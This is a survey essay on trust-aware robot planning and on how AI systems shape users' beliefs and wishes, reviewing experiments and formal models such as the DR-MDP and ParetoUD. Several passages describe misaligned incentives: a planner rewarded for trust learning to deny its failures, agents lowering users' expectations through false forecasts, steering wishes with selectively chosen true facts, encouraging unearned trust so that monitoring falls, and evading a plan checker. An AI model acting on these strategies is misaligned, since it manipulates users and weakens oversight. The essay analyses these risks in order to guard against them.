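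That twentyfold difference comes mainly from one task. At the highest level of trust, the explicable plan had a cost of 500 and the optimal plan had a cost of 19, so a robot that earned full trust and stayed explicable incurred a cost of 500 in every round. In the other three tasks, the explicable plan's cost never exceeded 17. The experiment shows that the policy can greatly reduce cost when explicable behaviour has a very high cost, but the size of the reduction depends on the researchers' choice of maps.

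Zahedi and colleagues also excluded everyone who had monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, since these people had seen little of its behaviour. The reported tests suggest this removed about a quarter to a third of the participants. But in this theory, rarely monitoring is a sign of high trust, so those excluded may have included some of the most trusting people. The comparisons of trust would be more convincing if they included everyone.

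### Estimating trust from what people do

The upper-level MDP assumes the supervisor's trust is known, so participants had to answer questions after every round. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) treats trust as hidden and estimates it from behaviour. The robot collects objects from shelves and can try alone or ask its supervisor to steer the arm. Alone, it succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones.

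A model estimated from 33 people doing 71 trials each has two levels of trust, high and low. When the robot tried a hard object alone, people let it continue 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. Success with an easy object did not raise trust from low to high, while success with a hard one did so 64% of the time. Asking for help with a hard object raised it 13% of the time, perhaps because the robot seemed careful.

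The best policy under this model is to ask for help with a hard object unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with this robot and 69 with the other. Some of that gap was probably luck. With these success rates and this scoring rule, no policy can average more than about 81, and by the researchers' estimates, never asking should average about 76.

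The model's estimates of trust rose with people's answers to a survey that the researchers kept out of the fitting. This supports calling the hidden state "trust", at least at the upper end, since nobody chose the three lowest answers. The estimates for unusual events are much less precise. Some probabilities that depend on low trust or rare failures have standard errors of 0.3 or more, and one reaches 0.56, which is more than half the range a probability can take. The predictions of a planner that relies on these estimates are therefore least certain just after something has gone wrong.

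### Trust that the agent has not earned

A more basic objection to trust-aware planning is that it can reduce monitoring of an agent that doesn't deserve trust. Explicable behaviour increases a supervisor's trust because it matches what she expects, and she then monitors the agent less, whether or not it is reliable. At the monitoring rates from the student experiment, about 28% of what the robot does goes unwatched at the lowest level of trust and 77% at the highest. If the robot's model of the task is wrong in 5% of jobs at both levels, the number of faulty jobs that go unwatched rises from 1.4 to 3.8 per hundred.

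The method's defenders can reply that monitoring has drawbacks too. In the experiment, the robot's map was right and the participants' was wrong, so people who kept stopping the robot were wasting time. Zahedi and colleagues say they assume the robot's model is correct, and acknowledge that this won't always hold. They suggest giving the robot some uncertainty about its model and a large penalty for failures that happen when nobody is watching, so that it avoids encouraging complete trust. This would help, but the robot then needs a good estimate of how often it is wrong, and much of the evidence for that comes from people who still check its work.

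*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust in a delivery robot responded to different strategies. A long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, but after the robot failed, denying the failure worked best for preventing a loss of trust. A planner rewarded only for trust would therefore learn to deny its failures. Rewarding it for the accuracy of the user's expectations would remove that incentive, provided the designer could measure that accuracy.

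Some planners benefit from keeping people uncertain. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller tracks the driver's slowly changing belief about whether the car will yield and her faster-changing driving strategy. Drivers who knew that the car would yield learned to block it, so one setting made the car hard to predict. A second setting made it predictable, and a third switched between the two.

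Thirty people drove 20 merges with each setting. Median trust, out of 7, was 5 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one. There may be good reasons for a car not to yield too easily in traffic. But the experiment shows that an agent can use a model of someone's expectations to keep those expectations vague as well as to correct them.

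### Coadaptive Value Alignment

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose a more general POMDP in which trust is only one part of the user's hidden state. They define it as

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{O},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{Z},\mathcal{R},\gamma\rangle,\qquad s_t=(e_t,p_t).$$

The sets $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ contain the possible states, actions and observations. The agent can observe the task state $e_t$ but not the person's internal state $p_t$, which may include trust, comfort, surprise and expectations of the agent's competence. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ describes how an action changes both states. Waiting counts as an action because doing nothing can also reduce trust. The observation function $\mathcal{Z}$ gives the probability of cues such as a comment or a facial expression.

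The agent keeps a probability $b_t(s)$ for each state and revises it after taking action $a_t$ and observing $o_{t+1}$:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\eta\,\mathcal{Z}(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\sum_s \mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that would explain the new cue. The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the shared drive example, the agent would first estimate how a preview changed the user's beliefs, then how likely someone with those beliefs would be to say nothing.

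The reward has two components:

$$\mathcal{R}(e,p,a)=\langle r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\;r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a)\rangle.$$

A plan can be judged by progress on the task and by the person's satisfaction. The best plan for one may not be best for the other, so the designer has to choose how to balance them. For instance, an agent might work more slowly for a while to rebuild a user's trust.

The agent's plan depends heavily on how the designer defines satisfaction. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that $r_{\text{sat}}$ could reward high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprise, depending on the setting. These goals can conflict. For example, an office agent that promises a result in two hours and delivers it in one may please its user by making her expectations less accurate. Tsoi and colleagues also note that people often prefer performance that improves over time to performance that declines,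 even when total output is the same. An agent that maximised satisfaction might therefore do its worst work first.

The proposal includes a small pilot using Spot, a four-legged robot. Students took turns steering it past obstacles to a goal and were told to drive either competently or incompetently. Other students watched without knowing which instruction the driver had received. Ratings of the robot's competence correlated strongly with the instruction, at 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for drivers, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking.

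The result supports the claim that people's impressions of a robot depend on how it moves. The pilot didn't test the POMDP, because a person steered the robot and no agent estimated anyone's hidden state or chose actions to change it. It also didn't examine whether an impression carries over to later encounters, whether satisfaction justifies a loss of speed, or whether people would give the robot different instructions afterwards. The drivers knew which instruction they had received, so their ratings are weaker evidence than the observers'.

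The framework also doesn't represent a changing specification separately. A designer could include the user's current wishes in $p_t$ alongside her trust, but a reward for satisfaction would then give the agent a reason to change those wishes. Tsoi and colleagues use the term "influential inseparability" for the related problem that an agent able to influence someone for the better can also influence them for the worse. They leave safeguards and models of how values drift to future work.

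### Separating beliefs from wishes

Researchers can estimate some parts of these models from behaviour, such as how often people monitor or interrupt an agent and how those rates change after a success or a failure. Users' beliefs are harder to infer. Mun and colleagues found that they could not determine drivers' beliefs about the car from actions alone, so they added assumptions about how beliefs affect driving. They then used estimates based on the same assumptions to check how well the controller tracked real drivers. Close agreement therefore shows that the controller is consistent with the model, but it can't show that the model describes what the drivers believed.

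| Part of the model | Evidence from people | What researchers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and reliance | Zahedi and colleagues and Mangalindan and colleagues estimated rates for different levels of trust | That a few levels of trust are enough |
| Change in trust after an event | Mangalindan and colleagues estimated it from behaviour | That the poorly measured effects of rare events are about right |
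| Beliefs about how the agent acts | Hanni and Zhang asked people directly, but about traffic | The list of possible beliefs, and how people revise them |
| The effect of beliefs on requests | None of these experiments measured it | The whole rule $G$ |
| What the user wants | The experimenters usually supplied the goal | That it stays fixed |

The planners don't yet use findings from other experiments on belief change, such as that people adjust their estimates of an AI's accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. An agent that assumes users learn faster than this may stop showing previews too soon.

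Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from people's decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Like the methods that Reddy and colleagues set out to improve, economists' standard method assumes that people's expectations match what happens. That may be reasonable for a car owner who has seen prices change for years, but it is a poor assumption for someone using a new agent, because it rules out expectation mismatch.

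Even without that assumption, one choice can fit many combinations of beliefs and wishes, as the labeller's choice of the safe action did. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that collecting a realistic number of further choices under uncertainty helps little, because people's expected utility depends on beliefs and wishes multiplied together. At the shared drive, a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 10 both give an expected loss of 5. Both lead to silence, so the agent can't tell them apart however often it observes that silence.

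Comparisons can be designed to recover people's shared goal even when their beliefs differ. In simulations by Marklund and Van Roy, two people had the same goal but different beliefs about how a robot could reach it, so they chose differently between segments of its behaviour. The method recovered the same reward function from both, and its errors shrank as it received more choices. It would still need a new estimate whenever their beliefs changed.

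A preview can help in a similar way by making the user's belief known. Once she has seen and understood that the agent is about to delete the files, her $q$ is close to 0. If she still says nothing, the files are probably worth less to her than the effort of objecting. Before it shows the plan, the agent can learn about her beliefs separately by asking her to predict what it will do. To estimate $G$, researchers could record people's predictions, show similar people different plans, and compare what they ask for on the next job. They would need to allow for the plan itself changing what people want, since a user who says nothing after a preview may have decided only then that she can do without the files.

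## When correcting expectations becomes influencing wishes

A preview that corrects a user's expectations can also change what she wants, and training an agent to satisfy her gives it an incentive to choose previews that do. Suppose the office worker hopes the agent will free 50 gigabytes on the shared drive, and her satisfaction is the space freed minus the space she hoped for. A quick job that frees 30 would score −20. Searching harder and freeing 35 would score −15. If the agent freed the same 35 but told her beforehand that 35 was realistic, it would score 0. Telling her to expect only 10 would raise the score to 25. Persuading her that a nearly full drive is nothing to worry about, so that she hoped for no extra space, would raise it to 35.

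The last three options leave the drive in the same state, yet a false forecast scores higher than a true one, and a change in the user's wish scores higher than both. An agent trained by trial and error could learn to favour the higher-scoring options without understanding the difference, just by repeating wording that had raised its score before.

The general model of repeated interaction kept the user's underlying wishes fixed. Once an agent can change those wishes, its designers have to decide whether to judge the agent by what the user wanted before the change or by what she wants after it.

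### Rewards that change with the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a *Dynamic Reward MDP* (DR-MDP):

$$\langle\mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R_\theta\rangle.$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$ are those of an ordinary MDP. $\Theta$ is the set of the user's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how she evaluates the agent, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ lets an action change the user's cognitive state as well as the task state. The reward for the same transition can therefore differ between her cognitive state before the action, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and after it, $R_{\theta'}(s,a,s')$.

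In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. His usual self scores doing nothing at 10 and showing a conspiracy theory at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing a conspiracy theory at 100.

Over three steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 30 by Bob's usual preferences. Showing him theories at every step earns −300 if all three steps are judged by his preferences at the start, and 300 if they are judged by his preferences at the end. If each step is judged by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him still earns more than doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function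 the user could come to have.

With only two steps, judging each step as it happens would favour doing nothing (20 compared with 0). Planning further ahead makes the conversion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for influence that changes a user permanently. If the agent can earn a higher average reward from the changed user than it ever could from the original one, influence becomes optimal over a long enough period. But short planning periods also cause problems, because a system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take into account that clickbait makes people stop trusting its recommendations.

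### Choosing whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such problems. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why protecting Bob isn't enough. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An AI assistant could give him the encouragement he needs to start.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
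|---|---|---|
| The user at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The user at the end | Converts him | Keeps him a poet until the last step |
| The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| The user as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| The user now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| One version of the user, picked by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
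| The user at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Every version of the user (ParetoUD) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging by the user's initial preferences satisfies an ambition that Derek no longer has once he is writing poems and scoring each step at −10. It would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist permanently if he was one when the developer recorded his preferences, even if he would have recovered on his own.

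Judging the system by the user's view at the end has an odder result for Derek. The system encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he goes back to liking the idea of poetry and gives the system a good final score. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF for chatbots, where people rate an answer after reading it and may rate it higher because it flatters them. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is closer to judging each step as it happens.

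Forbidding agents to influence a user's cognitive state protects both men. But a cognitive state includes beliefs, so the ban would also stop an agent from telling the office worker that the archive is full, unless she would have found out anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could model beliefs separately and judge outcomes as the user would if her beliefs were correct. That would allow honest previews, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

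The last objective in the table, *ParetoUD*, allows influence when every version of the user would score the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If several policies pass, the agent must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the user without making it worse for another. The problem is that different versions of a person rarely all agree, and when they don't, the agent can only do nothing.

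ParetoUD can also permit too much. In another example from the paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so an assistant could alarm him about dehydration until he aimed for three and drank two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD permits this policy. But Charlie's own score at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious. Each version judges the water with its own level of anxiety held fixed, so the comparison leaves out the harm of *becoming* anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly represent people's wishes about how their wishes should change.

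They also show that no formula based only on rewards and transitions will always pick the right self. Suppose an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she will be glad of it once she has more energy. The four rewards are the same as Bob's, so any such formula must give the same answer in both cases. Yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and the unconverted Bob. The difference must lie in something the rewards leave out, such as whether Diana had asked for a trainer or whether the system had misled Bob.

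### Modelling influence in order to limit it

Tsoi and colleagues accept that an agent built on their proposal could also influence people for the worse, a problem they call *influential inseparability*. But they argue that leaving the influence out of the model is more dangerous.

The clicks example supports them. A recommender system can learn to change its users without explicitly representing what they believe or want. Its designers then have no such representation to put limits on. With an explicit model, they could cap how quickly the agent raises a user's trust, or penalise plans that reduce the user's autonomy. Carroll and colleagues make a similar argument, comparing leaving influence unmodelled to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from it.

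But a planner that can predict how each sentence will affect the office worker is also better equipped to manipulate her, and Tsoi and colleagues reward it for satisfying her. The argument for modelling influence doesn't depend on that reward. Designers could leave satisfaction out of the reward and keep the model of the user in a separate program that checks the agent's plans, though an agent trained to get its plans past the checker might learn what the checker misses. A cap on trust doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, because it would slow down an honest agent that deserved more trust as well as a deceptive one.

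### Governing how wishes form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and make the development of people's wishes the main subject of alignment. They start from evidence that people construct many preferences while interacting with things and with each other. If so, an agent can't simply leave a user's wishes as it found them, because even the order in which it lists her options may affect what she comes to want. Teachers and doctors change people's wishes too, and we don't usually object unless they do it badly. Kanwal and Tran want the same kind of standard for AI systems, with stricter requirements for systems that have more influence.

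They model wishes in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and keep beliefs separate. They also separate what the agent does from how its designers arrange the interaction. The agent may then pursue the user's well-being only within limits:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between layers, as when a job taken to support a family leaves no time for the family.
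- The user should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- The agent should shift her wishes only so far, and only so fast, compared with a baseline.
- Factual errors that affect what she wants shouldn't grow.
- When the agent is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on total influence is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\;\le\;B,$$

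where $\theta_t$ now stands for her wishes alone, $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, $d$ is a measure of distance and $B$ is the influence budget.

The rules have to be applied together. Once converted, Bob would endorse his conversion, even though the agent had increased his factual errors and moved his wishes far from the baseline. The influence limit also has a gap because it compares only average wishes. If an agent pushed the user hard in one direction half the time and equally hard in the opposite direction the other half, the average might not change, and the formula would then show no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes would detect this.

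Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD. That isn't quite right, since doing nothing fails whenever another policy is better for one version of the user and no worse for the rest, but they are right that such policies will often be hard to find. Their own framework avoids the problem by leaving the hard choices open, including the distance measure, the baseline and the budget. They acknowledge that no intervention would be a poor baseline where someone's present wishes reflect addiction or discrimination. The company selling the agent will often set the budget $B$, and it may profit from a generous one.

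### True information that still steers

A simpler rule, without budgets or layers, would be that the agent may change a user's beliefs only by giving her true and relevant information, and must leave her wishes alone. If she then wants something different, she has reached that conclusion herself. This rule is also easier to enforce than a limit on influence, because a third party can check a statement against the files but cannot look up what she would otherwise have wanted. Model reconciliation follows much the same principle.

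Suppose the agent tells the office worker that nobody has opened most of the old folders for two years and that the nightly backup holds a copy. Both statements are true, but the agent doesn't mention that restoring a folder from the backup takes a week. She decides she no longer wants the folders on the drive, though she would have kept them if she had known about the wait. Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual errors allows this, because none of her beliefs is less accurate than before. But the agent has in effect chosen what she wants by choosing which facts to report.

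Requiring an agent to give *all* relevant facts isn't practical, because there may be hundreds and their relevance depends partly on what the user wants. Minimally complete explanations are designed to leave some facts out.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe monotonic explanations, which remain valid whatever else the user later learns. This suggests a better test for wishes, which is whether her decision would stay the same if she learned the remaining facts. The statement about the backup fails this test because the week's wait would change her mind. An agent can't run the test perfectly, but it can look for the strongest fact against its own plan and report it too.

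This still assumes that agents steer people only through the facts they present. Conversation may also steer people by what it gets them to think about, even when the agent recommends nothing.

### Experiments on assistants and wishes

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 American adults who gave written advice on three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text built from the three models' output. The researchers had told the models to support people's reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any values. After each dilemma, all participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

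The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, such as achievement, and away from social ones. Compared with the reading group, the shift was 0.51 standard deviations for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which involved no AI. Participants' ratings of a model didn't predict how far their priorities had shifted.

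The models' emphasis on personal interests may not be the main cause of the shift, because the reading group saw considerations from the same models and moved much less, in a different direction. Something about the conversation itself, such as having to explain one's thinking, may matter more. The conversations also made this stage about four minutes longer, and Rahman and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of talking from the effect of extra time. They contrast their result with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which chatbots instructed to change people's moral judgements produced changes that lasted two weeks. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer, although the two studies measured different things.

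Repeated use can change people's preferences over weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Both effects are small, about 0.12 standard deviations. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people randomly assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 among those free to choose their topic, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned impersonal topics, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. More than half the people who enrolled weren't in the final analysis, and the study recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they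 actually turned to.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people described an emotional experience to either an AI model or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. Most of this gap arose because people who talked to a stranger became less inclined to choose AI. The published group sizes show that about 62% of them had chosen AI before the conversation, compared with about 68% of the AI group.

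Neither result proves that anyone's underlying wishes changed. After the five-minute conversations, people rated the AI as much more supportive than they had expected (a rise of 0.91 standard deviations). Someone who has always wanted support and learns that AI provides more of it than she thought still has the same goal, but has changed her beliefs about how to meet it. In the month-long study, people also became more likely to choose AI when it had often validated their feelings. This is only a correlation, but if validation caused the change, the change would be harder to describe as learning a fact.

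*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 543 people in which guidance and feedback from a chatbot helped participants set better goals and plans, but didn't increase their commitment to those goals or their intention to act. Suggestions from the chatbot had no effect on the main measures, which concerned qualities such as how specific a goal was, but they could still have affected which goals people chose.

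People sometimes hand over such judgements themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe cases, those involving a distorted picture of reality, made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written, with one saying "it wasn't me".

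In most cases, the researchers could measure only the *potential* for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does next. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Training on such ratings could encourage the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues, although people who leave ratings may not be typical, and some may sincerely want to defer to an assistant.

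### Rewarding accurate beliefs

One remedy is to reward the agent for the accuracy of the user's expectations instead of for her satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happens. If the office worker gives a 95% chance that the agent will archive her files and it deletes them, her forecast scores $(0.95-0)^2\approx0.90$, where 0 is perfect. If a preview lowers her estimate to 5%, the score is 0.0025. An agent trained to reduce this error would gain nothing by telling her to expect 10 gigabytes when it could free 35.

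The developer has to compare her forecast with what happened rather than with the agent's report. Otherwise, the agent could score well by passing its own mistaken beliefs on to her. It could also improve its score by steering her towards requests with predictable results. Fixing in advance the tasks on which she makes predictions could prevent some of this. But accuracy alone doesn't protect her wishes, as the selective facts about the backup showed.

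### Comparing with no influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the user's cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing. A developer could measure this by comparing users who saw the agent's proposal with similar people who didn't. Random assignment makes this comparison possible for groups but not for one person, and opposite shifts can cancel out in a group average.

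The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the five-minute experiments, AI seems to have a large effect compared with talking to a stranger, but a small one compared with what people had chosen beforehand. Comparing people only with their earlier selves can also mislead, since even the group that only read a text in Rahman and colleagues' study drifted towards personal interests over the three dilemmas. An agent's inaction isn't neutral if the user expected help and takes its silence as approval.

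The baseline is more useful for detecting influence than for deciding whether that influence is acceptable. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student's development with how the student would have developed with a human tutor, because a tutor who never influenced students would be useless.

### Letting users inspect and reverse changes

An agent could also keep a record of how a user's standing instructions have changed and what it showed her before each change. The office worker might see that she had no rule about arranging folders until the agent showed her the archive sorted by client, and that she applied the same arrangement to the main drive ten minutes later. She could then remove the rule. The record would have to include anything the agent knew it had left out, because a list of true statements about the backup would look harmless even if the omissions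 had influenced her.

A wish is harder to reverse than a rule, because a converted Bob could read the whole history of his conversion and still decline to undo it. Letting an earlier self decide also causes problems. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to override either her earlier instruction or her present request.

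A delay would help where the change is temporary, as it was after the conversations about dilemmas. Before rearranging the main drive by client, the agent could wait a week and ask the office worker again without showing her the archive. This would work less well if she used the agent every day that week, since it might keep shaping what she wants.
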